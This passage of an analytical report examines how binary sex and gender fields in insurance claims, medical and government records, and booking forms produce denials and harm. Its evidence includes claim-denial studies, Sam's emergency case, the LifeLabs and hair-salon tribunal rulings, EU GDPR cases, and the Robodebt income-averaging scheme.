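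This is a form of abstention. It is more practical than code 45 because a member declares once and does not have to rely on every clinic knowing the right code. Priority Health also refuses to change a member's gender in its records just to get a claim through. But a review can take time and still end in a denial, and the member must put a sensitive fact on file before the insurer will look properly at the claim. The declaration also does not suit someone whose M is a typing error, because that person needs the record corrected.

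### What the override costs

An override code is easy to add to an old system and keeps the check running for everyone else, but it doesn't change the recorded sex of the patients who need it. If a clinic uses the KX code to get a transgender man's screening paid for, he is still listed as M in a database that may leave him out of the next round of reminders, and the clinic will have to add the code again next time.

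The practice also has to know that a claim needs the override. The mammogram case shows how this can fail even in a careful practice. If the practice learns about the conflict from a denial, the override fixes the claim only after someone has had to chase it. In *Coding for Gender-Affirming Health Care*, Chapman (2024) interviewed Jessica Kelley, a former coding manager at a non-profit health care provider. Kelley said that in the best case the patient never hears from her, because she finds the insurer's policy and fixes the claim first. A smaller clinic may have nobody with the time to do that.

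Kelley complained mainly that KX has too many meanings. Its official definition, "Requirements specified in the medical policy have been met", could apply to almost anything. Coders also use it for infusion pumps and to get past limits on mental health care. An insurer's software therefore cannot determine from the code alone why a coder added it, and insurers handle it differently. In Washington State's Medicaid system, Kelley said, KX sends the claim to a different fee schedule, so the claim does not always get past the sex edit. This is one coding manager's account and does not show how common the problem is, but the Utah and Mountain Health Co-Op policies also warn that KX has other uses.

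A code with only one meaning can expose the patient. Anyone who handles a hospital claim with code 45 can take it to mean that the patient is transgender. KX reveals less because it could mean something else, although the inference is easy when KX appears on the same line as an M and a cervical screening. Making KX more specific would help the insurer's software but expose the patient more. Claims also stay on file long after the bill is settled, and researchers use them. Both of the near-identical policies cite a 2016 paper by Proctor and colleagues on identifying transgender people in the Medicare programme.

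Code 45 also turns off more checks than the patient needs. A hospital might bill for a cervical screening for a transgender man who has a cervix but no ovaries, and accidentally add another patient's ovarian surgery. With code 45 on the claim, neither line can trigger a sex edit, so the mistake gets through unless another check catches it. On a doctor's bill, with KX on the screening line, the sex edit would still apply to the surgery. KX is the better design in this respect, although its meaning is vague. Neither code records which organs the man has, which is the information the insurer needs.

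Sometimes no override works and the patient has to get the insurer's record changed. Kelley described patients who had updated their details with the clinic but not with the insurer, which may ask for a birth certificate or state identity card as proof. She named Tennessee and Florida as states whose laws stop people from updating these documents. A patient there might have no way to make the two records match. If the patient is insured through a job, the request may have to go through the employer, and the patient would then have to come out at work to get the record corrected.

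### What section 1557 required

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination, including on the basis of sex, in health programmes that receive federal money. Under the government's 2016 regulation for that section, an insurer could not deny a claim for a service "ordinarily or exclusively available" to one sex or gender because the member's sex assigned at birth, gender identity or recorded gender was different. Louisiana Healthcare Connections, a Medicaid plan, quotes the regulation in its policy *Billing Requirements for Transgender Services* (2020). The plan took this to mean that it could not automatically reject a claim for a sex-specific service over a mismatch with its own records.

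The plan then told providers to use KX or code 45, and programmed its software to skip the sex edits when it found either one. A claim without either code would still be subject to the edits. The plan could argue that it was only asking for billing information, as insurers routinely do. A member could reply that the requirement was itself a limit based on recorded sex, because the plan did not ask for a code when the recorded sex matched the procedure. The member seems to have the better argument when the clinic did not know about the code, because the claim would then be rejected automatically, which the plan had just described as forbidden.

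The Department of Health and Human Services removed the provision in a June 2020 rule, shortly before Louisiana Healthcare Connections adopted its policy. The plan reviewed the policy in 2022 and left the old quotation in. The department brought back a similar ban in May 2024, but two months later a federal court in Mississippi blocked the parts of the new rule that concerned gender identity. In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, the same court set those parts aside nationwide, holding that the department had exceeded its authority by extending sex discrimination to cover gender identity.

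That decision removed the most specific federal protection against these denials, but the statute's ban on sex discrimination remained. A transgender man refused a screening could still argue that his insurer treated him worse because of his recorded sex, since it would have paid if his record had listed F. The Mississippi ruling makes a claim based on his gender identity harder to bring. It helps the insurer less in defending the refusal itself, because if sex in law means biological sex, the M is the error and the screening is appropriate care.

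## How often mismatched records lead to denied claims

No one seems to know how many valid claims US insurers refuse because of a patient's recorded sex. Insurers could count these refusals, since they label them with reason code 7 or 10. But searches of PubMed, the main index of medical research, and the wider web found no study that counts them. The closest large study counts denials of all kinds but doesn't separate out those caused by a conflict with the patient's recorded sex. Surveys and interviews describe such conflicts but don't count claims.

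### Denials of preventive care

*Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) examined US claims from 2017 to 2020 for 1.5 million privately insured adults aged 18 to 65. The study looked at 4.2 million services, provided in 2.5 million visits, from seven kinds of preventive care that insurers must normally cover without charging the patient, including contraception, breast cancer screening and wellness visits. It sorted the insurers' stated reasons for denial into five groups: services the plan did not cover, billing errors, lapsed coverage, problems involving other insurance, and everything else.

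Insurers denied 1.34% of visits. The paper calls this a share of claims, but its main table counts visits (33,564 of 2,507,943). About half of the denied visits involved a service that the plan did not cover, and 38% involved a billing error. Hoagland and colleagues cite a higher average of 17.3% for mid-level plans on the insurance marketplace, but that average is not limited to preventive care, most of which should have been free to the patient.

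Denial rates varied by income and race. The rate was 2.11% for patients with household incomes under $30,000 and 1.02% for those with $100,000 or more. It was 2.72% for Asian patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients, 2.04% for Black patients and 1.13% for white patients. When Hoagland and colleagues adjusted for the type of service, the area and the insurer, the racial gaps shrank but remained, and the poorest patients still had 43% higher odds of a denial than the richest. The adjustment also eliminated a gap between the least and most educated patients. Hoagland and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including language barriers, clinics' billing habits and automated claims processing, but do not test them.

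None of this separates denials caused by sex conflicts from other denials. If a clinic left off the KX code, the denial could fall under billing errors, which include missing modifiers, or under another heading, and the published totals would look much the same either way. Cervical screening is not one of the seven services. The data include each patient's recorded sex, and the main table has 21,994 visits for contraceptive services by patients recorded as male. Some of them may have been transgender men, and others may have had vasectomies or a wrong entry in the sex field. Comparing their denials with those of women who had the same procedures would be a fairly direct test of the sex check, but the paper compares denial rates only by income, education and race.

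The overall rate also cannot reveal a problem in a small group. If one visit in a thousand included a valid service that conflicted with the patient's recorded sex, and insurers denied a third of these, that would produce about 840 denials, or 0.03% of all visits. The total of 1.34% could include that many such denials, none, or several times as many.

An override code can reverse a denial only if someone resubmits the claim, and clinics in the study resubmitted only 32.4% of denied claims. Insurers left part of the bill unpaid for 93% of the denied claims, and the median unpaid amount was $385. Hoagland and colleagues presume that patients had to pay this, though they note that some clinics may have written it off.

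### Sex limits on insurers' websites

Dowshen, Christensen and Gruschow (2019), in *Health Insurance Coverage of Recommended Gender-Affirming Health Care Services for Transgender Youth*, studied insurers' published rules rather than their claims. In July and August 2016, student researchers read the online documents of 36 plans that often insured patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They mainly checked whether the plans covered treatments such as puberty blockers and hormones, but they also noted whether each plan flagged or denied services based on gender marker. Twelve plans did (seven of the 22 commercial plans and five of the 14 Medicaid plans).

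The examples include a booklet that let "female Members" see a gynaecologist without a referral for care that included cervical smears, a list of covered drugs with a symbol for gender-limited medications, and a search tool that required users to enter M or F before looking up a drug. Another example put AndroGel, a testosterone gel, in a male-only category and Depo-Provera, a contraceptive injection, in a female-only one. A transgender man might need both. He could have trouble getting the gel with an F on file, and correcting the marker to M could then make it hard to get the injection.

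The one-third figure counts plans, not members or claims. Dowshen and colleagues filed no claims, and they acknowledge that a patient who phoned the insurer or submitted a bill might get a different answer. The figure could overstate or understate denials, because a plan may flag a drug and still pay for it after a phone call, while a plan with nothing on its website may run a sex check in its claims software. The plans also served one region, and the students read the documents only a few months after the government issued its 2016 regulation against such denials, so some pages may have been out of date. A student typically took at least 50 minutes to review one plan, so a patient who wanted to know beforehand whether a marker would cause trouble would have had a long search.

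### What transgender people report

The 2022 US Trans Survey is much larger, but its best-known insurance figure is too broad to show how often mismatched records lead to denied claims. *Health and Wellbeing* (Rastogi, Menard and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 84,170 adults who took the survey online in late 2022. Anyone aged 16 or over who identified as transgender or nonbinary and lived in the US could take part. The researchers weighted the adult answers by age, race, education and region, but people with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond, and weighting cannot fully correct for that.

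In the U.S. Trans Survey, 26% of insured respondents had a problem with their insurer in the previous year related to being transgender. The survey's summary page, *Health*, gives refusals of hormones, surgery, gender-specific care and routine care as examples. The figure also includes problems that are not denied claims, such as an insurer having no surgeon in its network or refusing to update a member's name.

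In a separate item in the full report, 5% of 25,899 respondents said their insurer "denied me gender-specific healthcare because I am trans". For routine care, 3% of 40,126 respondents reported a denial, and for transition-related surgery, 20% of 22,285 did. People answered only the questions relevant to them, so these percentages have different bases and can't be added together or subtracted from the 26%.

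The 5% is the closest available figure to a rate for cases like the refused cervical screening, but it counts people who remember a refusal. It may include refusals unrelated to a claim edit, such as a staff member's decision. It misses people whose clinic fixed the claim before they heard about the problem, and women who aren't transgender but whose insurer entered M by mistake.

Respondents may also not know why an insurer refused to pay. In focus groups described in *Patient Perspectives on Gender Identity Data Collection in Electronic Health Records*, a young woman said that her public insurance stopped covering her injectable oestrogen after her marker changed to female. She paid $225 for a vial. A standard sex check should not block oestrogen for someone recorded as female, so the cause may have been something else.

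In the 2015 survey, 13% reported a refusal of gender-specific care. The two surveys had different samples, and Rastogi and colleagues warn against treating the difference as a trend, so the fall may not be due to override codes or the 2016 regulation. Refusals of hormones also fell, from 25% to 11%, and refusals of surgery fell from 55% to 20%. Override codes for sex conflicts would not explain most of these declines. Wider changes in coverage, or in who answered the survey, are more likely explanations.

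Insurers seem to refuse to change records more often than they refuse gender-specific care. In the report's main table, 16% of respondents could not get their gender updated and 12% could not get their name updated. The report's summary gives the 12% figure for gender markers, so one of the two is probably mislabelled. These refusals do not always lead to denied claims. A transgender man whose insurer refuses to change his recorded sex from female may find it humiliating, but his claim for cervical screening should pass the sex check.

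Other surveys mention the problem without measuring it. *Health Insurance and Access to Care for Trans People in Maryland* (Torres, Clements and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 750 people in 2023, lists the exclusion of transgender people from gendered services such as reproductive care as a barrier but gives no figure for it. Denial rates also leave out care that people put off or avoided. In the Maryland survey, 40% had postponed or skipped check-ups or other preventive care because they were worried about discrimination. In the national survey, 32% of transgender men had avoided seeing a provider in the past year because they expected mistreatment.

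### Changing the record to get a bill paid

*Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Data in Oncology* (Gold, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) draws on 62 interviews with clinicians, staff and administrators at 23 US cancer centres, conducted between September 2022 and August 2023. The interviews were mainly about how the centres collected these data, and billing came up as one of the difficulties. An interviewee at a large academic centre said that its billing software used the patient's legal sex and that some procedures were not allowed for a patient listed as male, so staff had to change the entry temporarily to complete the billing. Another interviewee said insurers had refused imaging because they did not accept ovarian cancer as a diagnosis in a man, and that staff spent a lot of time arguing with them on the phone.

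These accounts are good evidence that the workaround exists, since the people describing it had seen it used, but they do not show how many centres use it or how many patients it affects. Gold and colleagues finished their interviews before Medicare switched off its outpatient sex edits in April 2024, so some of the pressure may have eased since then.

The problem extends beyond American billing codes. For *The expectations of transgender people* (2020), Allory, Duval and colleagues interviewed 27 transgender people in western France in 2018, recruiting them through local associations, primary care providers and social media. French social insurance does not formally depend on gender, but some participants had trouble getting reimbursed because of local administrative practices. The paper gives cervical smears as an example but does not make clear whether insurers refused to pay for them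 or clinics could not perform them. One participant said that health insurers divided procedures into men's and women's, which had at one point left the participant "off the list". Evidently, a sex check can still occur somewhere in the administration even when the formal rule is neutral.

A claim can also get stuck before it reaches an insurer. *Patients Transgender Identity Resulting in Denied Claims*, a trade article for hospital staff, describes billing teams who may see a "medically unlikely" warning and have to change the patient's recorded sex before the claim can go out. If the clinic's software holds the claim back, the insurer never receives it, so no count of denials will include it.

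Patients sometimes accept similar arrangements. In *I just felt supported*, a study of family planning clinics, patients said some clinics billed transgender men's services, such as cervical screening, under their sex assigned at birth and added the cost of hormone blood tests to the same claims. *I don't like fitting a box, except the box I am* reports that three nonbinary patients accepted a wrong description of their gender in their records, and one a wrong diagnosis code, to keep their insurance or access to a clinician.

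These workarounds get people care, but they also change the data used to train later systems. Suppose a hospital changes a transgender man's M to F, bills for an ovarian scan and changes the entry back. If the insurer accepts the F, the paid claim describes a woman who had an ovarian scan. If an insurer then trained a model on paid claims to recognise billing errors, the data would include few or no men with ovarian scans, and the model would probably treat the next one as a mistake. The sex check would have removed the cases that could have shown it was wrong. An override code is better because it leaves the M on the claim, and the people training the model can look for the code.

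A temporary change to the gender entry can also persist after billing. If a research database copies the hospital's records while the entry says F, it will list the man as female until the next copy. According to the trade article, connected record systems can overwrite each other's correct gender entries. Patients in *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records* reported that old names and gender markers had come back after they changed them.

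Workarounds also make denials harder to study. According to *Doing Justice*, a paper on the ethics of this research, no known insurance claims database contains a current, self-reported gender identity. Researchers mostly identify transgender people by diagnosis codes, and some also look for hormone prescriptions that conflict with the recorded sex. They can find a man whose record lists him as F if he has a testosterone prescription. If his marker is changed to M, the prescription no longer conflicts with it, and researchers will miss him unless he has a relevant diagnosis code. A nonbinary patient who accepts an inaccurate diagnosis for insurance purposes will be counted, but under the wrong description.

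The resulting undercount is large. *Utilization and Costs of Gender-Affirming Care in a Commercially Insured Transgender Population* identified 0.04% of the people in a claims database as transgender in 2019, compared with 0.1% to 2% in surveys that ask people directly. If the surveys are right and the insured population is similar, the codes missed at least 60% of transgender members and perhaps nearly all. A denial rate for the members the codes identified might not apply to the rest, who may be less likely to have had transition-related care.

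### The figures needed for a rate

A claims study could avoid this difficulty by starting with claims in which a service or diagnosis conflicted with the recorded sex, instead of starting with the patient's identity. It would need to count those claims, how many of them the insurer denied, and how many of the denials were later overturned. Some of this data is already public.

The Louisiana Department of Health has published counts of Medicaid denials by standard reason code and by plan, but the plans do not appear to use the codes in the same way. In one table on emergency services, a plan reported 24,541 denials under code 16, for missing information or billing errors, and none under code 18, for duplicate claims. Three other plans each reported between 5,508 and 10,303 duplicates. The first plan probably received some duplicates too, and may have put them under another code. If a plan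 did the same with sex conflicts, a count of denials under codes 7 and 10 would be too low.

Massachusetts insurers report how many claims they paid and denied, and the reasons for denial, according to the Massachusetts Health Policy Commission. But they must sort every reason code into one of 11 categories, so denials for conflicts involving a patient's recorded sex are not counted separately. Even if the codes were reported separately, the claim totals would not show how many claims had such a conflict and were paid anyway.

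No public source seems to give the share of sex-conflict denials that insurers later reverse, and that share alone would not show how many valid claims they had denied. In a hypothetical year, an insurer receives 1,000 claims that conflict with the member's recorded sex, pays 600 and denies 400. Clinics resubmit 130 of the 400, close to the proportion that Hoagland and colleagues found for preventive care. On 90 of these, the clinic adds an override code, changes nothing else and gets paid, so the original claim was valid. On the other 40, the clinic corrects a wrong procedure code or a mix-up between patients, so the original denial was correct. Nobody reviews the remaining 270, so the insurer has denied at least 90 valid claims and possibly as many as 360, or between 9% and 36% of all the conflicts.

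To narrow that range, someone would have to read the charts for a sample of the 270. *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* describes a similar review of nine patients whose combination of entries for legal sex, sex assigned at birth and gender identity was unclear. Staff read the charts and judged that three were transgender and six were not. One of the six was a woman whose record listed her husband's first name as her preferred name.

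## What case reports, tribunals and inquiries show about harm

A single case examined in detail can show how a mismatched record causes trouble and who could have prevented it, because a doctor, a tribunal or a commission can go through the events in order. It cannot show how often such trouble occurs. These cases are also unlikely to be typical, since people tend to publish or litigate the ones that went badly, and usually nobody writes it up when a clerk notices an odd entry and corrects it.

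### A man with abdominal pain

*The Power and Limits of Classification* (Stroumsa, Roberts and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019) describes the best-known case. A 32-year-old man, called Sam in the paper, came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain. He told the triage nurse that he was transgender and that a home pregnancy test had been positive. He had not had a period for several years, and he had stopped taking testosterone and blood pressure medication after losing his insurance. He also said that he had wet himself, which can be a sign that a pregnant patient's waters have broken.

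Sam's electronic record listed him as male. The nurse ordered a pregnancy test, but attributed his high blood pressure to the missed medication and classed him as non-urgent. Several hours later a doctor examined him, and the hospital's test confirmed that he was pregnant. An ultrasound showed unclear signs of fetal heart activity. Part of the umbilical cord had slipped into the birth canal, where pressure on it can cut off the baby's oxygen. Staff prepared for an emergency caesarean but could find no heartbeat in the operating room, and moments later Sam delivered a stillborn baby.

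Daphna Stroumsa told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Daily Herald, that Sam "was rightly classified as a man" but that the classification "threw us off from considering his actual medical needs". If so, the M matched how Sam lived and looked and was not label noise, but it was a poor guide to whether he could be pregnant.

The record did not hide the pregnancy, though. Sam had told the nurse about his positive test, and the nurse took it seriously enough to order another. Someone who knew the relevant facts decided to leave him waiting for hours. Stroumsa and colleagues attribute this decision to unspoken assumptions about who can be pregnant, and argue that staff would almost surely have treated a woman with the same symptoms more urgently. This is plausible, but such a woman would have differed from Sam in both her record and her appearance, so the comparison cannot separate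 the effect of the M in his record from that of his masculine appearance.

Later accounts give the record a larger role in what happened. *Beyond the Binary*, a review of reproductive health care for transgender adolescents, describes the case as if staff evaluated Sam as a man with a non-urgent condition because the system showed his affirmed gender. It omits the pregnancy test the nurse ordered, which is the best evidence that the M in his record did not by itself determine how staff evaluated him.

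An F on Sam's record might not have helped him either. In EMRA's *What's the T?*, an article for emergency medicine trainees, a doctor recalls a patient with testicular pain whose record listed her as female. The doctor first thought someone had made an error or registered the patient under the wrong name. The registration was correct, and the triage note said that she was a transgender woman. Sam's nurse might have reacted the same way to a bearded man with an F on file. In both cases the patient had told the nurse the useful information, and the outcome depended on whether someone acted on it.

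The M in Sam's record probably did harm by giving staff no reason to question his non-urgent score. Emergency staff routinely consider pregnancy when a woman of childbearing age has abdominal pain, so a colleague who saw an F beside that score on the list of waiting patients might have questioned it. This is an inference, since Stroumsa would not say where or when the case occurred, and outsiders cannot read the triage notes or ask the nurse. The published facts also don't show whether an earlier examination would have saved the baby. Untreated high blood pressure raises the risk of stillbirth, and Sam had stopped his medication because he lost his insurance, before any hospital staff saw his record.

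*Beyond the Binary* asks how frequent cases like Sam's are. Researchers' counts of mismatched records in emergency care don't answer that question. *Emergency department presentations by trans and gender diverse people in Sydney, Australia* covers 340 patients who made 1,519 visits to one hospital over five years. The registered gender matched the patient's current identity in 47.1% of cases. By that measure, Sam's record and that of the woman with testicular pain were both correct. A hospital could score 100% and still have records that mislead staff about anatomy. The measure is more informative about respect for patients. Of those who received a discharge letter, 22.6% had one that used the wrong gender or a former name.

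Comparing how hospitals treat the same complaint would come closer. *Validation of a Methodology to Investigate Care Inequities for Transgender Patients* drew on 21 emergency departments run by the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, and selected patients whose main complaint was abdominal pain. It identified transgender patients mainly from registration forms that ask for gender and sex at birth separately, and from surveys sent before visits. With enough patients, this design could show whether transgender men with abdominal pain wait longer than other people. It would still miss anyone who had not filled in either the form or the survey truthfully, and a stillbirth like the one in Sam's case is so rare that another might not occur even across 21 departments.

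### The M or F at LifeLabs

Staff in Sam's case misread the patient despite having a correct record. At LifeLabs, a private company that runs medical laboratories in Canada, staff understood the patient well enough but had to fill in a field. On 29 October 2026, the British Columbia Human Rights Tribunal ruled on complaints from three patients about visits to LifeLabs clinics in 2019. The tribunal's *Recently released decisions* (2026) lists the case as *Moses and others v. Lifelabs LP and another*, 2026 BCHRT 225. The other respondent was Excelleris Technologies, a LifeLabs subsidiary.

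Noa Moses, who is nonbinary, went for a blood test. According to The Advocate's *A nonbinary patient needed bloodwork. Lab staff demanded a gender they weren't* (2026), staff told Moses to choose male or female and questioned Moses about their gender near a waiting area where other patients could hear. A staff member offered to call Moses's doctor to ask which marker to use, but could not reach the doctor. Staff then refused to draw blood unless Moses chose a marker.

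Devan Snow had a similar conversation within earshot of other patients at a clinic in Burnaby. LifeLabs refused to update Snow's gender information and kept using the sex assigned at birth. Vincent Viezzer, a transgender patient, brought a form from his doctor that was already marked M. CityNews' *B.C. lab ordered to pay $32K for misgendering transgender, non-binary patients* (2026) reports that one patient, apparently Viezzer, was misgendered on lab reports and later skipped necessary cancer screening to avoid being misgendered again.

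The tribunal found that the companies had discriminated against all three. It awarded them a combined 32,000 Canadian dollars for injury to their dignity, feelings and self-respect, and further sums for lost wages and the cost of expert evidence. It also ordered LifeLabs to update its policies and staff training on gender identity and to offer transgender and nonbinary patients a private space to discuss it. These orders would have let Moses and Snow discuss their gender identity without others overhearing, but Moses still would not have got a blood test unless the new policy also lets staff proceed without an M or an F.

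LifeLabs could have defended the field by pointing to tests with sex-specific normal ranges. Tribunal member Theressa Etmanski accepted that a patient's sex may be medically relevant to laboratory work, but wrote that there was "no evidence before me" that the company's standard was medically necessary or justified. In Canadian human rights law, once complainants show that a rule disadvantages them because of a protected characteristic, the service provider must justify it. The decision leaves open whether laboratories sometimes need to know a patient's sex, and a laboratory that brought evidence about particular tests might have a stronger defence.

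Moses's visit suggests why such evidence would be hard to find for a compulsory M or F. Staff would accept either letter, as long as Moses chose one. If the letter determined which normal range appeared beside the result, a choice made under pressure at a reception desk was a poor way to select that range. If the letter did not affect the result, the laboratory had no medical reason to insist on it. The plan to call the doctor made more sense, since a doctor might have known about Moses's hormones or anatomy. But the software had no field for that information, and when the call failed, staff withheld care because the form was incomplete.

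The tribunal's decision is good evidence of what happened to these three people, because the tribunal heard testimony that LifeLabs could contest. It did not have to determine how many other patients had faced the same demand. A compulsory field presumably affected every nonbinary patient who came in, but some will have picked a letter without complaining.

### Forms that ask for more than the service needs

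A form can exclude people even when no employee enforces its categories. A hair salon in Quebec asked customers who booked online to choose between a men's and a women's service. A nonbinary customer refused to choose either and could not book. The law firm Fasken's bulletin *A Verdict Making Waves in a Hair Salon* explains that the customer could still walk in, but would have had to hope for a free slot and pay more than people who had booked. The province's Human Rights Tribunal ordered the salon to pay $500.

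The salon showed no ill will. It told the customer to pick any option, since the stylist would adjust the service on the day, and later offered three free haircuts to settle the complaint. The Tribunal held that neither response was enough, because the customer would still have had to give false information about their identity to book online.

If the stylist would ignore the customer's answer, as the salon's defence suggests, the field did not describe the haircut. This weakens the objection that the options described haircuts rather than people, and that a nonbinary customer who picks "service for men" might only be asking for a short cut. The Tribunal did not require a third option. It would have accepted letting customers book in person or by telephone, or charging walk-in customers the online price. The salon's owners have said they will ask a court to review the decision.

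In Europe, the same kind of complaint has succeeded under data protection law. SNCF Connect, the online seller of French rail tickets, required every customer to choose *Monsieur* or *Madame*. Mousse, an anti-discrimination association, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint. The case then reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (C-394/23). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. In January 2025, the court held that a title is not objectively indispensable for selling a ticket, in particular where the seller wants it to personalise its messages (Court of Justice of the European Union, *GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). The company could greet customers politely without knowing their gender.

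The court also considered a stronger reason for asking: some night trains have compartments reserved for women, and a railway may need to know who can book them. It held that this could not justify collecting a title from every customer, including those who never travel at night. The same reasoning would support a laboratory that asks about sex only when a doctor orders a test whose normal range depends on it, more than it would support LifeLabs's rule. The laboratory would not need to ask a patient whose test has the same range for everybody.

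Neither ruling required evidence that the form had harmed many people. Mousse brought its case as an association, and the argument was about what SNCF Connect needed to know. Such cases are therefore easier to win than claims that depend on denial rates.

### Who decides what a field records

A government register that exists to identify people can't solve the problem by removing a field, so the legal argument is about whether an entry is accurate. *Deldits*, C-247/23, concerns VP, an Iranian who obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 by relying on his transgender identity. He also relied on certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology, which stated that he was born female and that his gender identity was male. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the Hungarian authorities granted him asylum on this basis but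 entered him in the asylum register as female.

VP later asked the authority to correct the entry under the GDPR, which gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The authority refused because he had not proved that he had undergone gender reassignment surgery. In March 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against the authority. Inside Privacy's *CJEU rules on right of rectification of gender identity* explains that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that an entry is wrong, but may not demand proof of surgery.

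The court's reasoning about accuracy matters more for other databases than the outcome does. It held that whether an entry is accurate depends on why the authority collected it. If the asylum register was meant to identify VP, the entry seemed to refer to the gender he lived in, not the one assigned at birth. Högberg and colleagues make much the same point about machine learning data with their idea of situated reliability, but the court's version is a legal rule that a person can use against a government.

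The rule's weakness soon appeared in Hungary. A woman whom the civil registry had recorded as male at birth asked to change the "sex" entry in a separate register of personal data and addresses. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), she relied on *Deldits* and argued that this register records "sex", not "sex at birth", and should therefore reflect the gender she lives in. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, refused the change.

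The two sides agreed about her history but disagreed about what the field was for. The M is accurate if the address register exists to repeat what the civil registry recorded, but it misleads officials if the register exists to help them recognise the person in front of them. A government has a legitimate interest in keeping its registers consistent, and a birth entry is easy to check. But if accuracy depends on purpose, the body that runs a register can defend almost any entry by defining the purpose to fit it. Schemas seldom state a purpose in enough detail to prevent this.

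Adding a value to a list does little for people who cannot meet the conditions for using it. D Dodds wanted to change the marker on their provincial identification in British Columbia from female to X. According to their complaint, set out in the BC Human Rights Tribunal's *2026 BCHRT 183* (2026), they could not do so because they had no birth certificate from the province. X was an available value, but the rule for changing the marker was designed for applicants born in the province.

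Staff can also cite a wrong entry to excuse how they treated someone. Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario Divisional Court orders new hearing on whether doctor misgendered trans man* describes the case of Mr Thorne, a Black transgender man who said that a receptionist and a doctor at a walk-in clinic repeatedly misgendered him after he asked them to use his correct name and pronouns. The receptionist said that she had relied on the health plan's record for his gender. Ontario's Human Rights Tribunal dismissed his complaint in 2024, but the court found that the tribunal had not clearly decided whether the staff had misgendered him despite knowing better. Canadian Lawyer reports that the court sent that question back to a different adjudicator and left the rest of the decision in place, including the finding of no racial discrimination.

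Reliance on the record fairly explains a receptionist's first mistake. It explains much less after the patient has corrected her, because the patient is a better source than the record. The court did not settle whether the clinic is liable. In both *Thorne* and Sam's case, the patient had already told someone what the record left out, which is easy to miss when people blame the software.

### Robodebt and the annual income figure

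The same kind of failure occurs with income, a much less contested category than sex, which suggests that these disputes are about data as well as gender. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments used income data from the tax office to look for people who had been overpaid. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

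Australian law based a person's benefit on their earnings in each fortnight, and recipients reported those earnings every two weeks. Employers, however, gave the tax office one total for the financial year, along with the dates of employment. The scheme compared the two sources and asked the recipient to explain any difference. If the recipient did not reply or could not produce payslips, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt from the result.

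Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The work then stops, and she spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. Her employer keeps her on its books and reports $26,000 for the whole year.

| | First 13 fortnights, working | Last 13 fortnights, on benefit | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 each | $0 each | $26,000 |
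| What averaging shows | $1,000 each | $1,000 each | $26,000 |

Suppose a simplified benefit pays $600 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $150 without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. Someone who earns $1,000 would lose half of $850, or $425, and receive $175. The software therefore calculates that the worker was overpaid $425 in each of 13 fortnights and generates a demand for $5,525, though she owes nothing.

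Every figure in the records is right. The employer paid her $26,000, and she earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed. If the employer had typed $62,000 by mistake, that would be label noise, and her payslips would show the correct total. Here the payslips would confirm the total that produced the false debt. The mistake is to treat one annual amount as 26 fortnightly amounts. Many different patterns of work add up to $26,000, and the annual total can't be used to tell which one occurred. This is categorical misspecification, involving time rather than anatomy, because the annual field merges 26 facts that the benefit rules need separately.

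Averaging does not always produce a false debt, which may have helped it to look reasonable. Under the simplified rules, someone who claims all year and earns $400 and $800 in alternate fortnights should receive $475 and then $275. The average is $375, which is also the correct payment on a steady $600. The errors cancel out because the payment falls at a constant rate between those two incomes. They stop cancelling when earnings cross a threshold. If earnings alternate between nothing and $2,000, the person should receive $600 and then nothing, or $7,800 over the year. Averaging gives $175 every time, or $4,550 over the year, which creates a false debt of $3,250. If earnings alternate between nothing and $300, averaging makes it look as if the government paid $975 too little. The largest errors affect people with irregular work, which is a common reason for claiming benefit.

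Unlike the patients at LifeLabs, recipients did not face a missing option. Their fortnightly earnings were recorded in payslips, bank statements and employers' payroll systems. The government had legal powers to get these records from employers, and its staff had often done so in earlier checks. The scheme saved that labour by leaving recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. A system that made no decision when it had only an annual total would have cost more to run and would not have raised the same debts.

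The Royal Commission could compel witnesses and documents, so it could trace responsibility much further than a case report can. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal still went to Cabinet without a warning that the law would have to change. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. The division by 26 mattered less than what officials did with the result. They chose to treat it as a debt, kept doing so after complaints and adverse rulings, and left it to people who often had the least time and money to prove it wrong.

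Robodebt is also exceptional because its debts could be totalled. They were all in one government's files, and a class action made the figures public. In approving the settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars against about 433,000 people. These debts had an unlawful basis, but some of the people may still have been overpaid. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to concede in 2019 that such debts were invalid, had received a demand for more than $2,700. When officials obtained her fortnightly earnings, they found that she owed $1.48. The government refunded the others without working out how many had owed similarly small amounts.

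## What audits of clinical calculators and learned models show

Many medical calculations are as open to inspection as Robodebt's division by 26. On MDCalc, a website that millions of clinicians use, a doctor enters a few facts about a patient into a short form, and a published formula gives a risk score or an estimate of disease severity. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, screened 821 of the site's tools in May 2025 and found 84 that ask for the patient's sex or gender. All 84 offer exactly two answers. They judged that 28 of these tools could have a high impact on care.

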